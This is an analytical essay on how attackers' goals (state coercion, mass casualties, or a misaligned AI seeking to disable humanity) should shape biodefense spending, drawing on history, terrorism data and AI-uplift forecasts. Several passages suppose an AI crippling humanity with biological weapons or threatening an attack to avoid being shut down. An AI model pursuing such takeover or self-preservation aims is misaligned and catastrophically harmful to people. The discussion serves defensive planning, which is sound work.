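# How Attacker Goals of Coercion, Mass Casualties or Human Extinction Change Biodefense Priorities

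## The planning problem: who attacks, what they want and what can be protected

Biodefense means preventing, detecting and surviving deliberate attacks with disease-causing organisms or toxins. It includes vaccines and drugs, laboratories that monitor for outbreaks, stockpiles of protective equipment and intelligence on weapons programs. Much of this also helps against natural outbreaks, but attacks are carried out by people with goals, and those goals matter when deciding how to spend money on biodefense.

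A hypothetical biodefense planner has one budget to defend against three possible attackers. A state wants a rival to back down in a dispute. A fanatical group wants to kill as many people as it can. A misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, aims to make humanity unable to stop it. The planner does not know which of them will attack, if any, and money spent defending against one may do little against another.

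The single planner is a simplification. The 2022 US National Biodefense Strategy has five goals and involves fifteen federal agencies (War on the Rocks, 2026). The health department leads on pandemics, the Defense Department on bioweapons and the Agriculture Department on crops and livestock, and no single body combines their work into one plan. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that the government has since stood down the White House function that coordinated such work. But the agencies' separate budgets still determine how the money is divided, whether or not anybody chose that division.

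### Why expected deaths cannot settle the spending

The obvious method is to multiply the chance of each attack by the deaths it would cause, then spend where a dollar lowers the product most. Here are three invented attacks, with numbers picked so that the products come out equal:

| Attack | Chance in a decade | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coerces a rival | 1 in 50 | 10,000 | 200 |
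| Group seeks mass casualties | 1 in 5,000 | 1 million | 200 |
| AI seeks to disable humanity | 1 in 40 million | 8 billion | 200 |

Suppose the planner finds a measure that would halve the deaths in any of these attacks. Expected deaths would fall from 200 to 100 in every row, but the measure would affect each attacker's success differently. The state's rival would lose 5,000 people instead of 10,000 and might still back down, which would give the state everything it wanted. The fanatical group would get half of what it wanted. The AI might fail altogether, because four billion people would survive.

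Or suppose a shelter program would keep 800,000 people alive through the AI's attack. The program would lower expected deaths by a negligible 0.02, but it might determine whether humanity survives.

The chance in the bottom row is also the hardest to estimate. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that he puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at roughly 1 to 3 percent within our lifetimes. That is one person's judgment, and no such attack has ever happened, so there is no record to check it against. But using 1 percent in the bottom row and assuming that everyone dies gives 80 million expected deaths. This makes the other two rows negligible, even after adjusting for a lifetime being longer than a decade. A planner who follows expected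 deaths would therefore base the whole budget on the least certain input.

Attackers also react to defenses. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security built a computer model to assess the risk from the deliberate release of 28 biological agents. A National Research Council committee reviewed the model in 2008 and objected that it treated terrorists' decisions as random events, an approach suited to natural disasters but not to people. Experts supplied the odds of each decision, and the committee noted that those odds did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. The committee wanted the model to calculate the probability of each choice from what the attacker seeks and what it can see of the defenses. In one of the committee's proposed replacements, the defender makes visible investments, the attacker picks its best attack in light of them, and the defender responds with whatever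 those investments have made available. In a model like that, spending against one attack can change the odds of the others. The committee advised against basing decisions on the 2006 model until the department had fixed it.

The committee wanted death and illness to remain the primary focus, with economic, environmental and agricultural losses added. A planner could try to keep the single figure by giving extinction much more weight, or by counting a forced concession as an equivalent number of deaths. But those weights are judgments about which attackers' aims matter most to defeat, and it is better to make them openly. Any workable budget formula therefore has to include the attackers' goals.

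### Three success conditions

The success condition of an attack is what it must bring about for the attacker to get what it wants.

A coercive attack is an attack, or the threat of one, meant to make an opponent concede something. Strategists distinguish compellence, which War on the Rocks describes as an effort to force an actor to do something, from deterrence, which discourages an actor from doing something. A biological threat could serve either purpose. A rational victim concedes when q × L is greater than C, where q is the chance that the attacker carries out the threat, L is the loss if it does, and C is the loss from conceding. Coercion can work without killing anyone, and the attacker may not even need a working weapon if the victim believes it has one. A government that expects its hospitals and power supply to keep working during an attack will estimate a lower L and can refuse.

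A mass-casualty attacker wants to kill as many people as possible. Each death counts equally toward that goal, so there is no threshold below which the attack has completely failed. Even a limited defense is useful, because it reduces the attacker's success in proportion to the lives it saves.

A disabling attack is meant to leave humanity unable to resist or recover, whether or not everyone dies. An attack that falls short of this threshold fails, even if it kills an enormous number of people, because civilization can still fight back, investigate and rebuild.

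The threshold for a successful attack depends on what the attacker needs. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes a study that used complete extinction as its test. He points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would fail that test, because more than 800,000 would survive and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI that only needs to keep humanity from interfering has an easier task, since 800,000 scattered survivors without power or factories could probably do little to stop it. Snyder-Beattie, crediting the earlier 80,000 Hours guest Ryan Greenblatt, suggests that an AI might gamble on crippling humanity with biological weapons, then rebuilding and attacking whoever was left. Vermeer's arithmetic is good evidence that extinction is hard to cause, but much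 weaker evidence that disabling humanity would be.

An attacker can also pursue a different goal from the one usually associated with its type. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Snyder-Beattie, suggested that an AI could threaten a biological attack to keep people from shutting it down. That would be coercion, and the defenses that matter would be those that let a government refuse the demand. Planners should therefore choose defenses based on what an attacker must achieve to succeed, and treat the type of attacker as a clue to what that is.

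### What can be protected, and from what

The budget can go toward four things. Essential workers are the people who must leave home to keep power, water, food, health care and similar services running. They are a minority, so a planner can afford to equip them well, for example with respirators that have a high protection factor (the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside). Continuity of industry means keeping enough production running to repair infrastructure, recover and make protective goods, since stockpiles run down and only working factories can refill them. The general population is everybody else. It is by far the largest group, so it would suffer most of the deaths in a large attack and costs the most in total to protect. A refuge is a place prepared so that some people survive even if almost everyone outside dies. It would barely change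 the death toll, but it could determine whether an attempt at extinction succeeds.

How well any of this works depends on how the pathogen reaches people. A human-to-human threat is a pathogen that people catch from each other, such as influenza or measles. An environment-to-human threat persists in air, soil or water and infects people from there. Valley fever, a fungal lung infection that people catch by breathing in dust, is a natural and fairly limited example.

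Mirror bacteria are the example that worries biosecurity researchers most. These hypothetical organisms would be built from molecules with the opposite handedness to those in all known life, so they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), nobody has reported making one and the capacity to do so is probably at least a decade away, but the harm could plausibly be catastrophic. Speakers at a 2026 National Academies workshop stressed how uncertain the subject remains, and Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at above 10 percent but no more than 80.

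The two classes of threat call for different spending. Against a human-to-human threat, a household with food and running water can protect itself largely by avoiding other people, so planners mainly need to worry about the workers who supply the food and water. Against an environment-to-human threat, avoiding people is not enough because the agent may enter the home in outside air, so homes need clean air as well as supplies. The agent may also attack the food supply, as WHO warns mirror bacteria could. A refuge that relied on remoteness alone might not be safe.

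### Deterrence by denial

Defenses can also discourage an attack by making it unlikely to achieve its aim, which is called deterrence by denial. Nuclear strategists in the 1960s distinguished it from deterrence by punishment, the threat to hurt the attacker afterward. Punishment requires an attacker who can be identified and has something to lose. Buchanan and colleagues report that attackers are widely expected to use biological agents covertly, which could make them hard to identify. Some attackers may also have little to lose, such as a group that looks forward to the end of the world or an AI with no cities to retaliate against.

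Denial avoids both difficulties. A War on the Rocks commentary from the COVID-19 pandemic described denial as preventing biological weapons from "having the effect that attackers intend" and argued that new technologies had made it more feasible than ever. Attackers intend different effects, so denial requires something different in each case. To deny a coercive attack, a government must be able to refuse the attacker's demands and must appear able to do so. To deny a disabling attack, it must keep enough people and industry functioning to avoid crossing the threshold, which it could do even if millions died. Defenders can only partly deny a mass-casualty attack, and they hope that a group expecting a poor result will give up or switch to a less destructive weapon. Snyder-Beattie thinks that good response measures could also make biological weapons less appealing to future AI systems. That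 scenario is speculative, as Wiblin said, but the measures would save lives even if they did not deter the AI.

A defense can deter attackers only if they know about it and believe it would work, so a secret stockpile can save lives but can't deter an attack. Disclosing the stockpile, however, invites attackers to study the preparations and look for weaknesses, as the National Research Council committee described.

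### Wanting an outcome and being able to cause it

A planner who knows an attacker's goal can work out what an attack would have to achieve, but not whether the attacker could carry it out. Participants at the Livermore workshop defined a threat as capability combined with intent, and they seldom found both in the same actor. Drawing on public US assessments, they were nearly sure that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran could develop biological weapons if they chose to. It is less clear whether these states intend to use such weapons, though North Korea is a partial exception. Some larger terrorist groups probably have the capability or could acquire it, but almost none want to use it. Apocalyptic groups may want to, but the participants thought they were too few and too small to have the resources.

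That last gap may be closing, though the participants doubted that AI would help a small group overcome every obstacle. Wiblin described the opposite fear, that with expert advice from AI, dozens of people might someday do what once took a Soviet program of thousands, and Snyder-Beattie agreed that this was troubling. AI is improving so quickly that a judgment made in March 2026 about what small groups cannot do should be relied on only for a limited time. Attackers' goals probably change more slowly, which is a reason to build the plan around them and to revisit the capability estimates often.

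Vermeer's study shows the same gap for AI. His team began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but ended less confident of it. They judged that a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, though this would be immensely difficult to achieve, mainly because some communities would inevitably isolate themselves. The team listed four things an AI would need to succeed. One is the goal of causing extinction, and the other three are capabilities.

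A weapon can also do more harm than its owner intended. Snyder-Beattie recounts two Soviet accidents. Smallpox from a weapon test over the sea reached a fishing boat, and the authorities had to quarantine and vaccinate the people exposed. An accident at Sverdlovsk sent a plume of anthrax over the city. Both accidents stayed relatively contained. If a state lost control of a contagious and very deadly weapon, a program meant for leverage could cause mass death that no one in its government wanted. People in the weapon's path would need the same protection as if a fanatical group had released it on purpose.

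## What states want from biological weapons

A government has territory, citizens and usually a conventional army to lose, so it risks more by using biological weapons than a fanatical group would. Analysts have proposed three reasons a government might take that risk: deniable sabotage, disruption of an opponent's army or economy, and retaliation as a last resort. Each calls for a different defense. Governments do not announce which they have in mind, so planners have to infer it from what a state has built, planned and hidden.

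### Inferring an aim from a record

The US State Department's annual treaty compliance report (2025) defines a state biological warfare program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop or keep biological agents for use or potential use as a weapon. Signs of such a program include weapons research, production plants, military training or plans, and actual use. Military plans are the best evidence of a state's aim, but they are easy to keep secret.

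The department assesses that Russia and North Korea have offensive programs today. It believes that Iran still intends to do offensive research and could turn legitimate work into weapons if its leaders demanded it, but it does not know whether they have told anyone to preserve that option. It says China had a program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It has seen no evidence that China dismantled that program, and it is concerned about recent Chinese military research on toxins. The department says much less about what these weapons are for. It judges that Russia could use them to support "a range of military objectives," a phrase too broad to separate most of the goals that planners need to distinguish.

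The public evidence is also thin. The department keeps some of its information classified, and Russia rejects the charges. After the 2021 edition, a Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman complained of a "lack of any conclusive evidence," according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, has no inspection system to settle the matter. Verification was still on the agenda when a working group of member states met in August 2026 (CBW Events, 2026). US intelligence has been badly wrong before. In 2002 it judged that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, but inspectors found none after the 2003 invasion.

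The agents that a program chose often indicate its purpose. The American program, which President Nixon ended in 1969, concentrated on agents that do not spread readily from person to person, several of which would have made most victims temporarily ill rather than killing them. The Soviet program had similar agents but also developed smallpox and plague, which are contagious. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2004) explains that non-contagious agents reduce the risk to the attacker's own troops, and that incapacitating agents might let an aggressor seize an objective without provoking nuclear retaliation that would end its regime. It adds that agents that cause epidemics are better suited to attacks on an enemy's population, where speed and precision matter less. The American choices therefore fit an army that meant to keep fighting near the people it had infected, while the Soviet choices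 also fit preparations for total war.

That inference is reasonable but not certain. Every kind of evidence about a program has at least one other explanation, so a planner should look for several kinds that agree:

| Evidence | Aim it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that sicken people but do not spread | Disruption with limited escalation | The state has more lethal agents that outsiders have not found |
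| Contagious agents | Attack on a distant population, or revenge | Program managers continued the work without clear orders |
| Military plans that name rear-area targets | Support for a conventional offensive | Armies plan for many wars they never fight |
| Standing orders to launch if the capital is destroyed | Last-resort retaliation | The state may also plan to use the same weapons first |
| Complete secrecy | Surprise or deniable attack | States hide banned weapons whatever they are for |

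A state's own explanation for its biological weapons deserves little weight. In 1995 Iraq claimed that it had developed its strategic chemical and biological weapons for deterrence, but UN inspectors found evidence that it had also planned surprise attacks.

Koblentz argues that biological weapons mainly attract states that want to overturn the existing order, because the weapons depend on surprise and because a state that relies on allies would lose support by using them. The history of chemical weapons fits this argument. He finds that in every twentieth-century war in which lethal chemical weapons were used, the state that started the fighting used them first. But there were only a few such wars, and chemical weapons act faster and are easier to aim than biological ones, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

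### Sabotage that a state can deny

Victims of a biological attack fall ill after a delay, and the outbreak may look natural at first, so a state might use such an attack to hurt an opponent without being punished. Roughly, a covert attack is worthwhile for the state if G is greater than a × R, where G is what the state gains, a is the chance that others convincingly identify it as the attacker, and R is the harm their response would do to it. Deniability is most useful for small attacks, because a bigger attack may gain more but also makes the victim investigate harder and respond more severely, perhaps on evidence that it would otherwise consider too weak.

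A recent case fits that pattern. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died in prison in February 2024. Two years later, according to *Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano, 2026), European governments at the Munich Security Conference reported that a potent natural toxin had been used on him. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) wrote that the United States had accepted the European finding as credible and might have to impose new sanctions on Russia under a 1991 law. If the finding is right, the attack needed to kill only one man, and no stockpile of vaccines or hospital equipment would have saved him.

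The case also shows that deniability may be only temporary, as do the anthrax letters mailed to American media offices and senators in 2001. In 2003, Koblentz cited the FBI's failure to identify the sender as evidence that forensic methods were limited, but the bureau named a suspect in 2008. A delay of that length might be enough for a state that needs to keep its secret only until a war or crisis is over.

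The US State Department judges that North Korea could probably deliver biological agents covertly, and Asia Business Daily reports that a US threat hearing in March 2026 covered the same possibility. These statements are about capability rather than intent, and North Korea has other ways to carry out covert attacks.

Uncertainty about who is responsible can also harm an innocent state. Koblentz describes a "catalytic war," in which a third party provokes two other countries into fighting by staging an attack that appears to come from someone else. Pilch and Pomper warn in *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* that governments could mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, or an attacker could use one as cover, and that either might lead to nuclear escalation. Spending on better attribution therefore reduces the risk of punishing an innocent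 state as well as improving the chance of catching the attacker.

### Disrupting an army or an economy

When the United States gave up its biological weapons, it said publicly that their effects were unpredictable and that they had little military use. The economist Thomas Schelling called them "ridiculous weapons" that nobody would want even if the other side had them. Koblentz thinks this view has misled people ever since. American officials also worried that a cheap and destructive weapon would spread to other countries. The United States could give up biological weapons because it already had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons program soon afterward.

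Koblentz agrees that biological weapons would be of limited use at the front, where delayed effects and changing weather make them suitable only for static battles. He sees more potential in attacks behind the front that slow supplies, reinforcements and headquarters. The United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq all developed doctrines for such attacks. American planners have worried particularly about attacks that would delay US deployments to the Middle East or Northeast Asia, because these deployments depend on a few large facilities staffed mostly by civilians.

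Suppose a state needs three weeks to seize a piece of territory, and its opponent's reinforcements would normally arrive in two. An illness that delayed the reinforcements by two weeks would give the state enough time, even if every patient recovered.

The same three countries also developed weapons and doctrines for attacks on cities and agriculture. Such attacks could weaken an opponent's economy or turn its public against a war. Because disease leaves buildings and factories intact, it may also appeal to a state that hopes to capture them. Koblentz cites the scholar John Steinbruner, who speculated that Soviet planners might have hoped to weaken Western European cities enough for an army to occupy them.

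Three governments paid for the weapons and wrote the doctrines, which is fairly strong evidence that states wanted these effects. The evidence that they could have achieved them is weaker, because no army has seriously tested such doctrines since Japan used biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

### Retaliation as a last resort

Iraq is the clearest case of a state holding biological weapons as a last resort. During the 1991 Gulf War, it kept a secret reserve of mobile missiles with chemical and biological warheads. Their commanders had permission to launch if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. The commanders could have used the missiles to avenge the regime, but the missiles could not have deterred an attack by the United States or Israel, which did not learn of them until Iraqi officials revealed them in 1995.

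North Korea seems to have made a similar mistake in the late 1960s. Its leaders reportedly acted more aggressively because they believed their new chemical and biological weapons would discourage a strong American response. The Americans did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully. North Korea then moderated its behavior and reconsidered how much the weapons could deter.

The political scientist Susan Martin argues that openly declared biological weapons would allow even small states to deter major powers from threatening their vital interests. Koblentz disagrees for two reasons. First, nobody can realistically test a biological weapon's effect on a population without infecting large numbers of people, whereas governments know from physics and many tests what a nuclear weapon does. Second, vaccines, drugs and filtered air can counter biological weapons, so a state with such weapons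 cannot be sure of inflicting unacceptable damage.

American preparations for the 2003 Iraq war offer some support to both sides. The military vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and health personnel against smallpox, which shows that a warned defender can reduce its losses. But by late 2003 the parallel civilian program had reached fewer than 40,000 people, far short of its goal of 440,000, so an attacker interested mainly in civilian targets would have had little reason to be discouraged. A weaker version of Martin's argument still holds, because a government may hesitate to overthrow a regime that has a biological weapon even if it doubts that the weapon would work. Koblentz himself accepts that such weapons may deter biological attacks by others or contribute to a state's general deterrence.

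### Why biological weapons make weak threats

A coercive threat works only if the victim knows who is making it or at least what that party wants. This creates a dilemma for a state that values deniability. If it remains anonymous, it has trouble bargaining, and if it identifies itself, the victim knows whom to punish. (An AI that threatened an attack to avoid being shut down would face a version of the same problem.)

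A state might try to avoid the dilemma by making its demand privately or hinting at a program it officially denies. That could frighten the victim without giving other countries proof. But the demand often reveals who made it, because few states would benefit from, say, a withdrawal from one disputed island. The state would then be the first suspect in any later outbreak, including a natural one.

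Secrecy causes a second difficulty, because a state has to reveal something about its weapon to make a threat believable, and that information may help the victim prepare. Koblentz quotes the political scientist Robert Pape's claim that strategies which depend on surprise "have no coercive value." This is too strong if he means that no such threat could ever work, since a victim may be frightened without knowing the details. But a biological threat is hard to strengthen for the reason Pape gives. An attack staged to prove that the weapon works would also give the defender a chance to study it.

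The earlier rule that a rational victim should concede when q × L is greater than C assumed that conceding ends the danger, which it might not if the weapon is deniable. Suppose a government sees a 20 percent chance of attack if it refuses a demand. The weapon would cause $1 trillion of damage if it worked, but nobody has tested it and the government thinks it has an even chance of failing. The expected loss from refusing is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $100 billion, compared with $200 billion for a reliable weapon.

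Now suppose the attacker could accept the concession, strike anyway and deny it. If conceding lowers the chance of attack only from 20 to 15 percent, it saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $25 billion, and the government should refuse any demand that would cost more. These numbers are invented to illustrate how doubts about the weapon and doubts about the attacker's promise multiply.

Governments may not weigh the threat so calmly. Koblentz notes that people fear disease weapons out of proportion to the harm they do, so even a small attack could have a large psychological effect. Panic might therefore lead a government to give a coercer concessions it would otherwise refuse.

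### Blowback and its limits

Travelers, refugees and soldiers could carry a contagious weapon's disease back to the country that released it, and that country's allies and trading partners might suffer first. The argument from blowback implies that rational states will therefore avoid contagious weapons, or at least avoid using them. In *Biodefense Blind Spot*, the physician Nabi (2026) counts these "boomerang risks" among the reasons for the taboo against biological weapons, along with disgust and international law. He points out that even the enormous Soviet program never used its weapons operationally, and he thinks COVID-19 strengthened the taboo by showing how much damage a disease can do.

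This argument is good for a state that expects to survive, but much weaker for a regime that expects to be destroyed, because that regime would no longer care about its trade or perhaps even its people. Iraq's standing orders show that a government can plan for revenge after its own defeat, but not that it would choose a contagious weapon, and Iraq's known biological warheads did not contain one. The Soviet Union is better evidence that a government might choose contagious weapons, since it invested in smallpox and plague despite having a large population to protect.

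But an investment of that kind may not reflect a considered decision by a state's leaders. Biological weapons programs are unusually secretive, which makes them hard to control. In May 1990 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, secretly ordered an end to weapons work at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that developed and produced biological weapons. Its head, General Yury Kalinin, inserted a loophole that preserved its funding, then withheld the order from the directors of his institutes. Jack Matlock, the US ambassador at the time, later concluded that the top leaders "probably did not know everything."

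Governments in other countries have also failed to fully control or understand their own weapons programs. CIA scientists kept a small stock of toxins after Nixon had ordered the destruction of all such material, and Congress did not expose this until 1975. In South Africa, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the committee overseeing the apartheid government's chemical and biological program had approved large sums for work it did not understand. Because a weapon may outlast any reason there was for making it, planners should not assume that it exists because a leader weighed the risk of blowback and accepted it.

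The risk of blowback also does nothing to prevent accidents, because they aren't deliberate. The Soviet releases of smallpox and anthrax described earlier both came from a program that was supposed to be under control. Secrecy made the anthrax release harder to deal with. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Official confusion remains a problem even where there is no evidence of weapons work. When an employee of a Russian plague research institute died in 2026, officials gave conflicting accounts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). If a disease were spreading, other countries would lose time working out which account to believe.

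Given the risk of blowback, a secure state is unlikely to start a pandemic deliberately, but state programs remain a possible source of one.

### Does pandemic preparedness defend against states?

If states mostly want limited and controllable effects, a biodefense budget built around pandemics may protect poorly against state attacks. Analysts disagreed about this in 2026. Nabi argues that the US government wrongly treats natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks as one problem. He thinks that this made sense when both kinds of pathogen had similar biological limits, but that AI and synthetic biology are changing that. Unlike a natural virus, a weapon might be designed with the defender's vaccines, drugs and monitoring systems in mind.

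He also thinks pandemic spending crowds out other work. By his count, the government allocated about $20 billion to pandemic preparedness in fiscal year 2024. Two years later, the federal center that evaluates advanced AI models for biological risks faced a proposed 35 percent cut. He criticizes the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy for acknowledging state weapons programs without discussing how to attribute an attack.

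In the Harvard study *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) favor a single system for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, because the same laboratories, monitoring networks and factories are useful whatever the cause, and officials may not know the cause at first. They consider traditional deterrence, by denial or by punishment, increasingly insufficient. They want the system to cover prevention, detection, attribution, response and recovery, so that adversaries lose confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage.

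The two positions overlap in several ways. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want a national attribution capability, including a permanent version of a government research program that looks for signs of genetic engineering. They want monitoring that reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of searching only for listed pathogens, which would partly address Nabi's complaint about systems tuned to natural disease. Both Nabi and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to evaluate advanced AI for biological risks.

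Analysts still disagree about how much of the pandemic budget would help against an intelligent opponent, and the answer depends on the item. A drug that works against one family of viruses is useful only if the attacker uses something in that family. Air filters block particles whatever organism they carry, which is why Koblentz favored filtered buildings. Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine fall somewhere in between. Nabi's spending figures show that the government spends much more on pandemic preparedness than on some specialized defenses, but they do not show that the pandemic money is useless against states.

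The value of pandemic preparedness against a state's biological attack depends on the state's aim. It would do almost nothing for the target of a covert poisoning, but it could help a great deal against an attack meant to keep port workers at home for a month, if protective equipment reached the port in time. If a defeated regime released a contagious weapon, the response would look much like a pandemic response, except that the government might also be fighting a war.

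### When a state has succeeded

A state succeeds when its opponent gives something up, stays out of a conflict or acts too late, without the state losing more than it gains. An attack that wins a concession still fails if the victim later destroys the regime responsible. A defender that cannot hold out may therefore still defeat the state's purpose by inflicting losses afterward that outweigh the gain.

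A defeated regime seeking revenge is the exception. It has no concessions left to win and may have no future to protect, so it can succeed simply by causing harm, which makes it a mass-casualty attacker.

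## What mass-casualty attackers want

Planners usually associate mass killing by disease with terrorist groups, cults and lone individuals rather than governments. The goals of these attackers vary at least as much as those of states, and only some of them measure success by how many people they kill. One group used a biological weapon to try to win a county election, while others have hoped to bring about the end of the world.

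### Four different aims

In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in rural Oregon, carried out the largest bioterrorism attack in American history to win two of the three seats on a county board. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025) recounts that the commune could get at most about 5,500 votes against some 14,000, so its leaders decided to make their opponents too ill to vote. To win, they would have had to keep more than 8,500 people from voting. The commune had about 2,500 permanent residents and its own medical company, but only a few members knew of the plan. The attack sickened 751 people and killed no one, and the commune lost the election. Investigators blamed poor food handling until members confessed during a later criminal inquiry.

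The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a much more violent aim. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, believed the cult had to start an apocalyptic war from which he would emerge as a new Christ, according to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023). In *Agential Risks* (2016), the philosopher Émile Torres adds that the cult expected people with good karma or Aum's protection to survive. Aum was well funded and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. It failed several times to make biological agents, then gave up and made the nerve agent sarin, as Luca Righetti notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 12 to 14 people, depending on the source, and injured thousands, but it did not start a war.

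Al Qaeda comes closer to wanting deaths for their own sake. It killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and tried to develop biological weapons. But Torres points out that it wants to change humanity, not destroy it, and a group with that aim has supporters it would rather not kill. *Going Viral*, a study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that COVID-19 probably discouraged such groups from using contagious weapons by showing how hard it is to control who gets infected. Al Qaeda never managed a biological attack, even though it had money, recruits and, until the American-led invasion of late 2001, a sanctuary in Afghanistan. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that Al Qaeda and Aum made stupid mistakes. He also noted that they mostly avoided contagious agents, which suggests to him that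 they lacked resources or expertise.

Some people want to end humanity. Torres argues that only somebody who wanted all other humans dead and was also willing to die would press a button that killed everyone. Most states and political terrorists value their own survival too much to press it. Some religious movements have wanted to destroy the world and others have committed mass suicide, but Torres found no notable group that combined the two. RISE, a tiny environmentalist group in Chicago, wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with enlightened people, so it needed survivors. Police arrested its two young founders in 1972 before they had hurt anyone.

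Attackers with the same motive can have different goals. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four goals: killing a large share of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Concern for nature led RISE to plan mass murder, but Ted Kaczynski, the American serial bomber, wanted to end industrial society for the same reason, and any deaths would have been a side effect. Kallenborn and Ackerman add a motive from moral philosophy, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else. This view could imply that ending human life would be a kindness, but they know of no violent group that has adopted it.

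They are also somewhat reassured that few groups are likely to seek human extinction. Among eight billion people, a few almost certainly want everyone dead, but one person would find it much harder than a group to cause a global catastrophe. A group needs an ideology its members can share, and few ideologies call for extinction. This protection would weaken if AI let an individual do work that now takes several people.

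### How rare attacks have been

The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019. *Going Viral* counts 38 of them, or about 0.02 percent, as biological. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) found 33 in the same database, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. The Oregon attack probably accounts for 751 of those injuries.

A broader count gives more events but not many more deaths. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a database that includes plots and threats, and found 123 biological events from 1990 to 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. Over the same period, chemical weapons killed 965 people in 434 events, about 15 times as many per event. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites another list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between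 1972 and 2014. Only the 2001 anthrax letters caused any deaths, killing five people.

These databases rely on public sources, so they miss plots that governments stopped and kept secret, and they probably undercount events in countries with little press freedom. Those gaps are unlikely to hide a large death toll. A single successful attack with a contagious agent could kill more people than all the recorded attacks combined, but the databases can't be used to estimate how many, because *Going Viral* found no evidence that terrorists have ever carried out such an attack on a large scale.

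### Weak motive or weak capability?

Attacks may be rare because few people want to commit them, or because few of those who do are able to. History supports both explanations. Aum and Al Qaeda wanted biological weapons and failed to produce effective ones. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and almost none of them attack anyone. The anthrax letters appear to be an exception, since the man the FBI eventually named worked at an Army biodefense laboratory.

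The distinction between capability and intent matters because AI assistance mainly affects capability. As a rough model, the number of capable attackers each year is N × c × w, where N is the number of people, c is the share who could make and use a weapon, and w is the share of those who would try. The behavior of trained biologists is good evidence that w is tiny. But if AI made c ten times larger and w stayed the same, there would be ten times as many capable attackers.

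Analysts disagree about whether w would stay the same. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that many malicious people have only average skills, and that AI would give the ability to attack to those most likely to misuse it. Righetti assumes the opposite, estimating that about 0.3 in a million PhDs with laboratory training in biology would try to make a virus as a weapon in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. There is little data to support either view.

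AI could also make weakly motivated attackers dangerous by shortening the work an attack requires. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, only 32 percent would continue for three months and 8 percent for a year, perhaps because easier weapons are available. Someone who would give up after three months would not finish a year-long project, but might finish if AI shortened it to two months.

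### What AI might add

Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, modeled the narrow threat of an individual or very small group engineering a virus to start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI helps attackers plan and enables an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of people able to make such a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because he thinks the newly capable people are less likely to try. He does assume that AI would double the share of people without PhDs who would try. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave slightly lower numbers.

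Two surveys asked about any human-caused outbreak, including accidents. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which appeared in July 2025, collected estimates from 46 experts and 22 general forecasters. The experts considered several hypothetical AI capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at diagnosing failed experiments. According to Moulange, AI systems can already do this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future laboratory trial showed that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

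| Estimate | Event | Chance without the added AI help | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 | 0.15% a year | 1.0% a year |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% a year | 0.6% a year |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk*, median expert | Human-caused epidemic kills 100,000 | 0.3% a year | 1.5% a year |
| Parry and colleagues, median forecaster | Human-caused outbreak kills at least 100,000 or costs $1 trillion | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.7% in 2028 |

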